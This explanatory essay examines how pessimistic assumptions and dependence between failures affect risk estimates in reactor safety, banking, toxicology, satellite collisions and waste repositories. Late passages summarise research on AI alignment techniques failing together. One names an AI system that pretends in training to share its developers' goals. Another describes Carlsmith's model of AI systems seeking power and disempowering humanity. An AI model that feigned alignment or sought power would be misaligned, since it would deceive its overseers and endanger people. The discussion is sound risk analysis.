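This counts in favour of stacking pessimistic inputs. In that calculation, the margins in the heat, the power distribution and the number of emergency pumps were large enough to make up for an error about the coolant pumps that nobody knew about when the rules were written, so a plant could have been safe even though its supposed worst case was not the worst.

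The protection was weaker than it looked, though. By 1982, according to Stello's paper, the company put its realistic result at 1,900 to 2,000°F, and it could not rule out a break that would push the temperature above 2,200°F if the pumps stopped at the worst moment. Combustion Engineering's limited best-estimate work found any delay acceptable, but some breaks of 2 to 4 inches overheated the core when one high-pressure emergency pump was assumed to have failed, which is a reasonable assumption.

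NRC staff had asked the manufacturers whether the need to stop the pumps was a real safety concern or just a product of the rules, and the manufacturers said it was real. The staff added that Appendix K gives less margin for small breaks than for large ones, where engineers had come to trust that margin. For small breaks, its only significant conservative assumptions were the decay heat, the power distribution and the worst single equipment failure, which are the three inputs that Babcock & Wilcox had relaxed.

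Experiments reduced the doubt about the models but did not remove it. In test L3-6 at LOFT, a small experimental reactor in Idaho, researchers opened a small break and left the coolant pumps running. The NRC then required each company with an approved computer model to reproduce the results, and all but one did so acceptably. Yet the NRC's *Resolution of TMI Action Item II.K.3.5* (1983), a letter to plant owners, reports that models that had all predicted the test adequately gave different results for full-sized plants. The staff attributed this to subtle differences between the models and gave substantial weight to the judgement of the designers and utilities, nearly all of whom believed that stopping the pumps late could damage the core in some small breaks.

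The plant's design also mattered. *Effect of reactor coolant pumps following a small break* (1982), a set of calculations from Los Alamos National Laboratory, found that vent valves in the Babcock & Wilcox design reduced the harm from water plugging the bends in the coolant pipes. The effect was enough to favour stopping the pumps early in that plant.

### What stopping the pumps early costs

The July instruction was safer for small breaks, but operators need the coolant pumps in other emergencies. One is the rupture of a steam generator tube, which lets reactor water leak into the steam system, as happened at the Ginna plant in New York State in 1982. Running pumps make it easier to cool the reactor evenly and control its pressure, and without them operators have more to do and more chances to make a mistake. In its 1983 letter, the NRC noted that such events are much more likely than a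 small break, and asked plant owners to weigh the risks of stopping the pumps early against those of leaving them on.

The manufacturers looked for a signal that would distinguish the two situations. Westinghouse proposed stopping the pumps at a low pressure that most other events would not reach. Babcock & Wilcox proposed stopping them only when the water was no longer safely below its boiling point. Combustion Engineering preferred to stop two pumps immediately and the other two only after operators had confirmed a loss-of-coolant accident. This kept some forced flow through the core and gave the operators much more time to work out what was wrong.

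The 1983 letter replaced the July instructions and left the decision to each plant, subject to NRC inspection. NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, written for the owners of Westinghouse plants, says that stopping the pumps had never been considered the ideal solution. The staff had recommended stopping them automatically only until someone found a better solution. For Babcock & Wilcox plants, NRC's *Implementation of TMI Action Item II.K.3.5* (1986) accepted the owners' case for letting operators stop the pumps by hand.

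Leaving the pumps out of a calculation hid the danger in small breaks, but it is still cautious for events in which the pumps only help. NRC's *Issue 9* records that the agency considered listing the question of when to stop the pumps among its unresolved safety issues, but decided against it. Its licensing evaluations of other plant disturbances did not rely on the pumps being available, so the answer did not affect them.

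### Power that fails a few seconds later

A related problem surfaced in the 1990s. Designers had prepared plants for a pipe break and a loss of outside power at the same moment, which sounds like the hardest combination. NRC's *Issue 171* covers the case where the power fails shortly *after* the break.

At most plants, an emergency diesel generator cannot start all the emergency pumps at once, so the controls connect them in sequence. If outside power fails as the pipe breaks, the diesel starts and the sequence proceeds. If power fails some seconds later, several pumps are already running on the outside supply, and the diesel may have to take the whole load at once unless the controls disconnect the pumps and restart the sequence. Engineers at the Surry plant in Virginia had found a deficiency that could overload the diesels this way, and other plants turned out not to be designed for the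 delayed failure either.

Overload was only one of the possible failures. The timers that control the sequence could lock up. Circuit breakers could lock open to protect themselves from repeated switching. Connecting a diesel generator out of step with motors that were still turning could wreck both. Water could drain out of pipes during the interruption, so that restarting the pumps sent a damaging shock through the pipes.

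An earlier NRC study had dismissed the delayed failure as too unlikely, because it treated the break and the power loss as independent and put the chance of the second at about 1 in 1,000. But a break shuts down the reactor, which suddenly removes a large generator from the grid and can itself bring down the outside supply. For a first estimate, the NRC therefore tried probabilities from 0.1% to 30%. It guessed the upper end from plant records in which 15 of 41 partly or wholly local power failures had cut off all outside power. It also assumed a 50% chance that the diesel would reconnect badly out of step, and that this would always destroy the emergency cooling beyond recovery. At Surry, with 0.016 breaks of all sizes expected per year, the top of the range gives

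0.016 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0024 core-damage accidents per year,

or about one in 400 years. The bottom of the range gives one in 125,000 years.

Applying the highest figures to all 108 US plants implied about ten core-damage accidents over their remaining lives. The NRC knew this was too pessimistic, because it thought that probably no more than 10% to 20% of plants were in the worst condition. It still gave the issue high priority in 1995 and commissioned a more detailed study.

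*Evaluation of LOCA With Delayed Loop and Loop With Delayed LOCA* (Martinez-Guridi, Samanta and colleagues, 1997) modelled the separate ways the equipment could fail, which the plants' own risk studies had not covered. It found that the sequence could be a dominant contributor to a plant's risk, but that its contribution varied by orders of magnitude between designs. Diesel overload and locked circuit breakers mattered most. The NRC concluded that the risk was far smaller than its first estimate and closed the issue without new requirements. Assuming that both failures happened at once had left a real accident sequence out of the analysis, and the pessimistic estimate that later included it greatly overstated the risk.

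### Why fully pessimistic analysis became rare

The IAEA's 2019 guide to reactor safety analysis sets out four options, which differ in where the analyst is pessimistic:

| Option | Computer model | Which systems work | Conditions at the start and boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Pessimistic | Pessimistic | Pessimistic |
| Combined | Best estimate | Pessimistic | Pessimistic |
| Best estimate plus uncertainty | Best estimate | Pessimistic | Best estimate, with some at their most unfavourable |
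| Realistic | Best estimate | Best estimate | Best estimate |

The guide counts the first three options as conservative, each less so than the one before. Best estimate plus uncertainty combines the uncertainties statistically, so it accounts for how unlikely it is that every parameter is at its worst at once. In practice, analysts often mix it with the combined option, using best estimates where they have plenty of data and pessimistic values where they do not.

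Early analysts favoured the fully conservative option partly because it saved work. They assumed that if one sufficiently severe calculation met the limits, many similar accidents would too. The guide now advises against the option for most new work, partly because pessimistic choices may hide important phenomena. In the pump case, every small-break calculation stopped the pumps at the start, so none could show the froth collapsing later.

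A more realistic computer model alone would not have revealed the accident. Three of the four options still call for pessimistic assumptions about which systems work, including whether the coolant pumps have power, so an analyst using any of them has to find out which assumption is the pessimistic one. For the combined option, the IAEA requires sensitivity studies to justify the choice of inputs. A study that varied when the pumps stopped could have found the problem in 1979.

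The guide still makes an exception where knowledge is limited. Analysts most want a margin in such cases, but they are also least able to tell which assumptions will provide one, as was true of small breaks before 1979.

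## Limits on each part that do not limit the whole

When the NRC stopped treating a pipe break and a delayed power failure as independent, the highest probability it tried for the power failure was 300 times the earlier figure. A higher estimate of how often pipes break would not have made up for this, since doubling that estimate would only double the calculated frequency of both failures happening together.

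### Two safeguards that can fail together

Suppose harm occurs only if two safeguards fail, and let p and q be their failure probabilities. The probability that both fail is p multiplied by the probability that the second fails when the first has failed. An analyst who assumes the failures are independent uses q for that conditional probability, but its true value may be much higher or lower.

The analyst can still set limits without knowing it. Both safeguards cannot fail together more often than either one fails, so the joint probability is at most the smaller of p and q. The chance that at least one fails is p + q minus the joint probability. Since this cannot exceed 1, the joint probability is at least p + q − 1. Therefore

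max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p, q).

These are the *Fréchet limits*, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who proved in 1935 that no narrower limits are possible without some information about the dependence (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004, *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*).

For two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, the limits are 0 and 10%:

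| Assumption | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| They never fail together | 0 |
| They fail independently | 1% |
| They fail independently, and each fails twice as often (20%) | 4% |
| Whenever one fails, so does the other | 10% |

If the analyst still assumes independence, doubling both failure rates as a precaution gives a joint failure rate of less than half the possible 10%. Each rate would have to rise to about 32% to reach 10%. The gap is wider for more reliable safeguards. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, assuming independence gives one joint failure in a million demands, but the upper limit is one in 1,000. The analyst would then have to multiply each rate by about 32 to make up for the wrong assumption.

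The model is monotone in p and q, so the analyst has chosen the right direction for both. But dependence acts as a third parameter, and assuming independence may give it an optimistic value. Ferson and colleagues suggest that components with similar manufacturing and repair histories might only be positively dependent, meaning that they fail together at least as often as they would if independent. The probability that both fail then lies between pq and the smaller of p and q, so independence is the best case.

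### Common causes

A *common-cause failure* occurs when one event, such as a fire, a flood, vibration, contamination or a manufacturing fault, disables several components. According to Ferson and colleagues, such failures can often dominate random hardware failures in engineering practice.

Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 demands, and one in ten of those failures comes from a fire that disables both. The fire alone causes a joint failure once in 10,000 demands, and coinciding separate failures add less than one in a million. Joint failure is therefore about 100 times as likely as it would be if the safeguards failed independently. Doubling the rate of separate failures would raise the total by only about 2%.

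The correlation between the two failures in this example is only about 0.1. Ferson and colleagues list several myths of risk assessment, including the belief that analysts can safely ignore small correlations. Small correlations may make little difference to an average, but risk analysts usually care more about rare, severe outcomes.

*Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty* (2024) gives the example of a lender with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of default, and a correlation between them below 0.1. In the worst case, the once-in-a-thousand-years loss is 50 times what the lender would calculate before such a loss had occurred. A figure like this could arise if an event with a chance just above 1 in 1,000 made every customer default. In years without that event, the lender would see more than about 20 defaults only once in a thousand years.

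Dung and Mai (2025) apply the same reasoning to AI in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the probability is 10%, and nine of the ten techniques add nothing. The probability that every step towards an AI catastrophe occurs also depends on whether the steps are independent, so multiplying their individual probabilities can be misleading when they may share a cause.

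Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them, to find out which techniques might fail together. One condition is that an AI system learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals. Three techniques that are easy to add to current systems share almost all their weaknesses. These techniques train a model on feedback from humans, on feedback from another AI, or on supervision from someone less capable than the model. All three rely on the same basic training process and on the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing one.

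Two other techniques had largely different weaknesses. In one, AI systems debate each other before a human judge, and in the other, developers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it assigns no probabilities. A shared weakness is a reason to doubt that two techniques fail independently, but it does not show how often they would fail together.

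Dependence between two accidents can reduce risk when either one is enough to cause harm. If their probabilities are p and q, the chance of at least one lies between the larger of p and q and their sum (capped at 1). For two 10% accidents, that range is 10% to 20%, and independence gives 19%, close to the worst case. A shared cause lowers the chance of harm by making the accidents coincide. Which assumption about dependence is pessimistic therefore varies with whether harm requires both accidents or only one.

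### Losses that disappear one at a time

Limits on losses can fail to add up even when hazards really are independent. Consider a hazard with a 0.9% chance of causing a loss of 100 and no other effect. Its 99th percentile loss, the level that losses exceed no more than 1% of the time, is 0. Now add a second, independent hazard of the same kind. The chance of at least one loss is

1 − 0.991² ≈ 1.8%,

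so the 99th percentile loss for the pair is 100, although the two separate limits add up to 0. With ten such hazards, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.991¹⁰ ≈ 8.6%.

Banks call this percentile *value-at-risk* and have long used it to calculate how much capital they need. The Basel Committee's *Messages from the academic literature on risk measurement for the trading book*, a survey for banking supervisors, describes a pair of rare, large losses like this one as the favourite textbook example of how the value-at-risk of combined losses can exceed the sum of their separate values. It also notes that a bank facing such a rule has an incentive to split into subsidiaries, since their separate requirements may total less than the original one. Similarly, an analyst who divides one 1.8% hazard into two 0.9% hazards can remove it from a calculation that uses only each hazard's 99th percentile.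 Something similar can happen when AI developers set thresholds for one kind of danger at a time.

The effect persists when everyday fluctuations are added to the all-or-nothing losses in the example. Suppose each of two investments has gains and losses that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, plus a 0.9% chance of losing a further 10. The 99th percentile loss is about 3.1 for each investment and 9.8 for the pair, well above the 6.2 obtained by adding the two separate figures.

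More often, adding the separate limits gives too high a figure. For ten independent losses that follow the same bell curve around zero, the sum of the 99th percentiles is about 3.2 times the 99th percentile of the total. The Basel Committee reports that when losses jointly follow a normal distribution, the sum of the separate value-at-risk figures is never lower than the value-at-risk of the total. The sum can be too low when losses have heavy tails, meaning that extreme losses are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. The survey concludes that the conditions that rule out too low a sum do not generally hold for market losses.

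### Why perfect correlation may not be the worst case

It's tempting to deal with unknown dependence by assuming that everything goes wrong together. For two safeguards that must both fail, this does give the upper limit. For a percentile of total loss, it may not. Here are four ways in which the ten 0.9% hazards could occur:

| How the hazards occur | Chance of any loss | 99th percentile loss | Average loss in the worst 1% of cases |
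|---|---|---|---|
| All ten together | 0.9% | 0 | 900 |
| Independently | 8.6% | 100 | 136 |
| Never two together | 9% | 100 | 100 |
| Always exactly eight together | 1.125% | 800 | 800 |

Each hazard has the same 0.9% chance in every row, and the average total loss is always 9. If the ten hazards only ever occur together, the loss is 1,000 when they do, but this happens less than 1% of the time, so the 99th percentile is 0. The highest possible 99th percentile comes from slightly smaller disasters that happen slightly more than 1% of the time.

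*An Academic Response to Basel 3.5* (2014) shows the same effect in a more realistic case, with eight heavy-tailed risks of a kind common in data on banks' operational losses. The 99.9th percentile of the total loss can be anywhere from 31 to 465, depending on how the risks are related. Perfect dependence gives 245, just over half the maximum. In the worst arrangement, the risks are large at the same time, but within those bad outcomes some are smaller when others are largest, so the total stays close to one high value. Perfect dependence instead combines the largest losses, which makes the most extreme totals even larger but the percentile lower.

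According to the same paper, banks often report the perfectly dependent figure as an upper bound and then deduct 10% to 30% for diversification. In this example, the bank would then hold capital of about 170 to 220 against a possible 465. The paper does not claim that the worst arrangement is likely, and says researchers still need to find out which kinds of dependence produce values between 245 and 465.

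The last column of the table shows *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. A single 0.9% hazard has an expected shortfall of 90, so the expected shortfall of ten together cannot exceed 900, however they depend on each other. Having all ten occur together therefore gives the lowest value-at-risk but the highest expected shortfall. The Basel Committee has proposed replacing value-at-risk at the 99% level with expected shortfall at 97.5%. This restores the guarantee that the limits on each part add up to a limit on the whole, but expected shortfall is harder to check against past losses, and both measures are hard to estimate for very rare events.

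### Eight chemicals with no visible effect

Toxicologists often set limits for one chemical at a time. Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002), in *Something from "nothing"*, tested whether chemicals that appear to have no effect individually can have an effect together. They chose eight that weakly imitate the hormone oestrogen, including bisphenol A, parabens and genistein, and measured their effects on yeast genetically modified to respond to such chemicals.

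The researchers mixed the eight chemicals in proportion to their potencies, so that no single one would dominate. Each was present at well below both its no-observed-effect concentration, the highest tested level with no detectable effect, and the concentration that produces 1% of the maximum effect. The separate effects would therefore add up to less than 8% of the maximum, but the mixture had a substantial effect, clearly larger than their sum. *Independent action*, which combines effects as if they were independent probabilities, also clearly underestimated it. *Concentration addition*, which adds the doses after adjusting for potency and then calculates the effect, agreed very well with the measurements.

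Howard and Webster (2012), in *Contrasting Theories of Interaction in Epidemiology and Toxicology*, explain the difference with a "sham combination", a mixture in which the supposedly different chemicals are all the same one. Suppose that a dose x produces a share x²/(1 + x²) of the maximum effect, one of the curves they discuss. A dose of 0.1 then produces about 1% of the maximum, but eight such doses, 0.8 in total, produce 39%. This happens because the effect is small at low doses and then rises steeply, not because the chemical interacts with itself. If the effect were instead x/(1 + x), which is nearly a straight line at low doses, eight doses that each produce 1% would together produce only about 7.5%.

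*Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish* reports a similar result from a later experiment in live fish. A mixture of oestrogenic chemicals had an effect of more than 50%, although each chemical was at a concentration that had no effect by itself.

Later work suggests that doses usually add up for chemicals that act in similar ways. Kortenkamp's *Ten Years of Mixing Cocktails* reviewed a decade of research on hormone-disrupting chemicals and found good evidence that adding doses predicts the combined effects of those in the same category. In *Additive Mixture Effects of Estrogenic Chemicals in Human Cell-Based Assays*, Evans, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2012) tested mixtures of up to 17 chemicals. They describe growing evidence that adding doses predicts oestrogenic effects well in laboratory tests, although some studies have found small deviations.

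Clear evidence of *synergy*, a combined effect greater than the separate toxicities would suggest, is much less common. The National Academies' *Aggregation*, a chapter on combining risks, describes a US Environmental Protection Agency database of 331 studies, fewer than 3% of which reported clear evidence of synergy. Most measured interactions were within a factor of 10 of what adding the doses predicted. But when the agency examined a random sample of 32 studies, it found only one with an appropriate design, suitable statistics and a justified conclusion. Most of the studies tested pairs of chemicals for immediate lethal effects, and fewer than 10% looked at long-term harm. The chapter reports that for smoking combined with radon or asbestos, adding the separate effects may underestimate the harm by a factor of 3 to 10, though researchers disagree about asbestos.

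To allow for added doses, regulators divide each dose by its acceptable level and require the results to add up to less than 1. Eight chemicals at half their acceptable levels would each pass separately, but their results add up to 4. Adding also works when any one hazard is enough to cause harm. If ten hazards each have a 0.1% chance of causing a loss, the chance of at least one loss is at most 1%, however the hazards are related.

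### How to narrow the limits

The main objection to the Fréchet limits is that they are often too wide to use. A regulator who always took the upper limit would treat ten safeguards, each with a 10% failure rate, as no better than one, so the designer would have no reason to install the other nine. Wang and Zitikis (2018), in *Weak comonotonicity*, consider the assumption of perfect positive dependence too restrictive for various practical problems and sometimes unrealistic.

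Ferson and Long (1995), in *Conservative Uncertainty Propagation in Environmental Risk Assessments*, nevertheless see such limits as a middle course between traditional worst-case analysis, which they note many people consider far too pessimistic, and random simulations that lack information about correlations, which can be too optimistic. Their method takes the probability distribution of each input as given and calculates limits on the result that hold for every possible dependence between the inputs. This partly answers the complaint about pessimism, because it doesn't set every input to its worst value, and it doesn't require assuming that the inputs are independent.

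A recent version of this method, in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026), divides each input's range into slices with known probabilities. It finds the highest and lowest model results for every combination of slices, then considers every way of assigning probabilities to the combinations that matches the known probabilities for each input. This handles models much more complicated than a pair of safeguards, but the limits can still be wide if the analyst knows nothing else.

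Some information about dependence narrows the range more than other information. Knowing that two failures are positively dependent raises the lower limit on their joint probability from 0 to 1% in the 10% example, but leaves the upper limit at 10%. For totals, *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5* reports that a limit on the variance of the total loss can narrow the range of value-at-risk considerably. A correlation coefficient may not help at all, since even uncorrelated risks can sometimes reach the worst value. An analyst also cannot find the full range by trying different correlations in a simulation. Ferson and colleagues point out that the software uses only one of the possible forms of dependence for each correlation.

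More useful evidence comes from testing safeguards together. If the first fails 10% of the time and the second stops at least 70% of the cases that get past it, both fail at most 3% of the time, whether or not their failures are independent. Ten safeguards cannot all fail together more often than any two of them do, so a limit on how often two fail together also applies to all ten. But the tests have to include the conditions that might defeat several safeguards at once. Ferson and colleagues warn that components designed to work independently may stop doing so in an abnormal environment such as a fire, so a low rate of joint failure in normal operation is not enough.

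## When assuming more uncertainty lowers the estimate

Assuming more uncertainty can lower a calculated probability when a model averages over a probability distribution. This effect is called dilution, and satellite operators routinely have to deal with it. It cannot occur if the analyst reports the highest risk anywhere in a range, because a wider range still contains every value from the narrower one.

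### Worse tracking, lower collision probability

When forecasts bring two objects in orbit close together, operators have to decide whether to move one of them. Tracking data give an estimated miss distance D, with a typical error S. The objects collide if the true distance is less than R, their combined radius. The standard calculation centres a two-dimensional bell curve on the estimated position and adds up the probability inside a circle of radius R. If S is the same in every direction and well above R, the collision probability is roughly

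P ≈ (R²/2S²) × exp(−D²/2S²).

As S grows, the second factor rises towards 1, because poor data can rule out very little. The first factor shrinks, because the satellites fill a smaller share of the area where they might be. For two objects with an estimated miss distance of 5R, P is about 0.6% when S is 2R. It peaks near 1.5% when S is about 3.5R, then falls to 0.4% at 10R and 0.02% at 50R, about one-seventieth of the peak.

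In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) attribute the fall in estimated risk to the shape of the dangerous region. A collision can occur only within a small, bounded region, so a wide enough distribution must put little probability on it. A beam, by contrast, breaks under any load above its strength, so if the best estimate of the load is below that strength, more uncertainty raises the calculated chance of failure, up to one half. An analyst who suspects dilution can therefore start by checking whether harm occurs only within a narrow region or at any value beyond a threshold.

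More variation in a satellite's motion can sometimes make it safer. Balch and colleagues imagine an operator who knows that two satellites will collide and can only fire an unreliable thruster in a random direction. The more widely the thrust varies, the better the chance of a miss. This works because the thrust changes the orbit itself, which recalculating the orbit from worse data does not do.

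Operators see dilution in reverse as an encounter approaches. A week ahead, the uncertainty S is large and the collision probability P is low. As new tracking data reduce S, P rises, then usually drops sharply once the data show a miss. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (Carpenter, Davison and colleagues, 2025) cites the asteroid 2024 YR4 as a recent example of this pattern, in which better observations can at first make an impact look more likely.

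### Direct hits that raise no alarm

For any given S, the collision probability is highest when the analyst estimates a direct hit (D = 0), and it is then about R²/2S². At S = 10R this is 0.5%, so the analyst will always be at least 99.5% confident of a miss, even if the satellites are about to collide. According to Balch and colleagues, errors this large relative to the satellites are normal, because satellites are metres across and the errors in their predicted positions are usually hundreds of metres.

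Operators compensate by acting on small probabilities. Balch and colleagues examined the threshold of 4.4 in 10,000 above which NASA's collision-warning team treated an encounter as high risk. Once S exceeds about 34R, or about 170 metres for a combined radius of 5 metres, the collision probability falls below that threshold even when the estimate is a direct hit. NASA's *Step 2*, a guide to assessing close approaches, now requires action above 1 in 10,000, which raises that limit on S to about 71R, or roughly 350 metres.

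Some collisions escape notice well before the cutoff. If two objects are really heading for a direct hit, tracking errors make exp(−D²/2S²) equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The chance of missing the collision is therefore the alarm level divided by the highest possible P:

| Position error S | Highest possible P | Direct hits missed at 4.4 in 10,000 | Direct hits missed at 1 in 10,000 |
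|---|---|---|---|
| 10R | 0.5% | 9% | 2% |
| 20R | 0.125% | 35% | 8% |
| 50R | 0.02% | all | 50% |
| 100R | 0.005% | all | all |

Carpenter and colleagues simulated the case in the first row, with errors of 100 metres and a combined radius of 10 metres. Of 10,000 predictions for a direct hit, 2% gave a collision probability below the alarm level of 1 in 10,000. An operator who took the alarm level to be the chance of wrongly dismissing a collision would underestimate that chance by a factor of 200.

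In the same simulation, 99.5% of the predictions put the objects further apart than their combined radius. Errors in two dimensions tend to lengthen a short distance because there are many more ways to miss a target than to hit it. Elkantassi and Davison (2021), in *Space Oddity?*, point out that this can badly bias the usual estimate of collision probability, although the data still allow accurate inferences about the miss distance.

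### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues consider the satellite case one instance of a general defect. Their *false confidence theorem* covers the smooth probability distributions that most Bayesian methods produce for an unknown quantity. They prove that, for any confidence level and any frequency below 100%, there is a false statement about the quantity that will receive at least that much confidence at least that often.

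For example, suppose a room is at exactly 20°C and the thermometer's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1°C. The statement "the temperature is not between 19.99 and 20.01" is false. An analyst who centres the same bell curve on the reading gives that 0.02-degree interval a probability of at most 0.8%, because the curve's density never exceeds 0.4 per degree. So whatever the thermometer reads, the analyst is at least 99.2% confident in the false statement. The general proof also uses a small region around the true value. If the region is small enough, the statement that the value lies outside it is false but gets a high probability.

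Stated like this, the theorem looks nearly trivial, because nobody would ask about that interval without already suspecting the answer. More data would shrink the interval needed to produce the effect but would not remove the effect. Balch and colleagues accept that analysts must check case by case whether the affected statements matter. They matter for satellites because operators act on the affected statement, which is that two objects will miss each other.

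They trace the problem to the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite must add up to 1. Poor data justify little belief in a collision, but under this rule all remaining belief must go to "no collision". Martin (2019), in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, proposes degrees of belief that need not add up to 1, so that both can stay low when the data are poor. He also requires that a false statement receive 99% belief at most 1% of the time.

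### Alarms that grow with uncertainty

Ordinary confidence regions satisfy this requirement. Balch and colleagues would draw one around each satellite's predicted position and move a satellite whenever the regions overlap, after allowing for the satellites' size. If the regions extend four standard deviations from the prediction, each contains the true position about 99.9% of the time. By the Fréchet limits, both regions contain the true positions at least 99.77% of the time, however the tracking errors are related. Even if every encounter was heading for a collision, at most 0.227% would end in one. This guarantee assumes that the errors are unbiased and follow a bell curve with the stated standard deviation.

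Another remedy is to keep only the second factor of the formula for P. If the satellites' size is negligible, exp(−D²/2S²) is a *P-value*, the chance that tracking errors alone would produce an estimated miss at least this large if the satellites were actually on course for a direct hit. It rises steadily with S. For an estimated miss of 5R, it is 4% at S = 2R, 36% at 3.5R and 99.5% at 50R. The usual collision probability equals this P-value multiplied by R²/2S², so it is always lower. *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (2025) derives a relationship of this kind and compares the two methods on a large set of encounters from NASA.

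A P-value of 99.5% means that the data give no reason to rule out a collision, not that a collision is 99.5% likely. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest an alarm level of around 1% for P-values, much higher than the usual level for collision probabilities. They tested both measures on 19,317 real encounters, altering each to produce one hit and one miss. The P-value separated hits from misses better, so its advantage does not come only from a stricter alarm.

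Salvatore Alfano proposed, as a third option, keeping the estimated distance fixed, shrinking S and using the highest probability that results. For an estimated miss of 5R this gives 1.5%, however large the original error. The result is not a true maximum, because new tracking usually changes the estimated distance as well, and the probability can rise much further if that distance moves towards zero.

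All this caution costs manoeuvres. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, applied two of the remedies to about 11,000 past encounters of twelve NASA spacecraft. They counted how many encounters with diluted probabilities would have required action:

| Time before closest approach | Usual probability above 1 in 10,000 | Alfano's maximum above 1 in 10,000 | 95% uncertainty region touches the other object |
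|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 33 | 75 | 335 |
| 2 days | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 3 days | 59 | 111 | 378 |

Alfano's method roughly doubles the number, and the overlap rule multiplies it by 6 to 10. Hejduk and colleagues doubted that operators could sustain either increase once a new radar began detecting many more objects.

### A fair bet that is not a ceiling

Defenders of the usual calculation can reply that a low probability is often the right answer when the data are poor. Hejduk and colleagues compare the satellites to two cars somewhere in a large car park. If we don't know where the cars are, they are probably not side by side, because most pairs of cars aren't. This reasoning is sound for pairs of cars in general, but it uses no information about these two in particular.

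Carpenter and colleagues explain that the usual collision probability is the Bayesian answer if every relative position was equally likely before tracking began. That assumption oddly covers infinite space, but they found that limiting the positions to the volume that operators screen usually changes the result very little. The satellites fill so little of this volume that the prior chance of a hit is often around one in a million. At that rate, an operator who misses 2% of direct hits will suffer a collision in about one encounter in 50 million.

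A Bayesian probability is also an average of the probabilities that better data might produce. At D = 5R and S = 50R, 0.02% means that perfect tracking would reveal a collision in one case in 5,000 and a miss in the rest. If the prior is right, 0.02% is a fair betting rate. But it cannot serve as an upper bound on the operator's later estimates, because in that one case the probability would rise to 100%.

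Martin accepts part of this defence, agreeing that anyone with genuine prior information should use it. He criticises default priors that are used when knowledge is missing. It is unclear whether the satellite prior is genuine. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, warn that adding up collision probabilities may not give the long-run frequency of collisions, because the calculation contains a questionable hidden assumption. Actual collisions are too rare to resolve the question. Carpenter and colleagues count only one that they can classify as a missed detection, the 2009 collision between Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251.

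NASA's operational case is different. Manoeuvres carry their own dangers, such as stuck thrusters, and interrupt the satellite's work. Poor data also make it hard to tell which manoeuvre would help, so a safe one has to be larger. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, therefore presume a miss until good evidence points to a collision. They add that caution at every step of a decision can make it impossible to tell how cautious the final result is, which is the usual complaint about stacking pessimistic assumptions.

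Hejduk and Snow also compare poorly tracked objects with untracked debris. In a NASA simulation of low orbits, about 92% of the objects large enough to disable a satellite were too small to track. Operators accept that risk every day, so they see little sense in extreme efforts to avoid a poorly tracked object that may well pass at a safe distance. The comparison is a persuasive argument against burdensome manoeuvres but a weaker one against easy precautions, because operators can take no precautions against a fragment they cannot track. With a known object, operators often have time to gather more tracking data first, which Balch and colleagues also recommend.

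None of these replies makes a diluted probability an upper limit. Hejduk and colleagues label a low probability from poor data "no conclusion" in their own summary of possible outcomes. They disagree with Balch mainly about what an operator should do when the data support no conclusion.

### Radiation doses spread over time

Analysts of nuclear waste repositories use the term *risk dilution* for a similar effect. They simulate how buried waste might leak over hundreds of thousands of years, average each year's dose across the simulations, and may then compare the peak of that average with a safety limit. If they are less certain when the waste will leak, the average dose spreads over more years and its peak falls.

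Suppose a leak from a nuclear waste repository would give people nearby 1 millisievert a year for 1,000 years, and the limit on the average dose is 0.1 millisieverts a year. If the analyst knows when the leak will begin, the average dose peaks at 1 and the repository fails. If the leak could begin at any time in a span of 100,000 years, the chance that it is under way in a given year is about 1%, so the average dose is about 0.01 and the repository passes. With a span of a million years, the peak would fall to about 0.001. In all three cases, people living nearby during the leak would receive 1 millisievert a year.

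The low average is the right expected dose for a person who will live in one particular year, just as the low collision probability can be a fair bet. To find out how bad the dose will get for whoever is there at the time, the analyst can take the peak of each simulation first and then average the peaks. That gives 1 millisievert in this example, however uncertain the timing. In general, if d(t) is the dose at time t,

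the highest average of d(t) ≤ the average of the highest d(t).

The two sides are equal only if all the simulations can peak at the same time, so a wide gap between the sides is a warning of dilution.

As with the unreliable thruster, some spreading is real. A thousand containers that leak at different times each release a little waste, so the total dose stays low throughout. But if one event, such as a change in the groundwater, makes them all leak together, the dose is high whenever that event happens. Treating uncertainty about a shared event as variation between containers therefore underestimates the peak dose.

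### Multiplying the steps to an AI catastrophe

Some estimates of catastrophic risk from AI also multiply uncertain probabilities. The best-known, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published in 2021, has six steps: suitably capable AI systems are developed, there are incentives to build them, they are difficult to align, they seek power, they permanently disempower humanity, and this causes a catastrophe. Carlsmith's figures gave a risk of about 5% by 2070, which he later raised to about 10%.

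In 2022 an essay written for a prize competition tried to "dissolve" much of this risk, using a method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humanity has seen no sign of alien civilisations. The essay's author asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step in a modified set of six, assuming that advanced AI would exist. A computer then drew one answer for each step at random, usually from different people, and multiplied the six answers together, repeating this 5,000 times.

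About half of the products were below 3%, because a single low answer makes the whole product low, however high the others are. The essay's headline figure of 1.6% was the geometric mean of the odds, found by averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back to a probability. The ordinary mean of the same products was about 9.7%, roughly six times as high.

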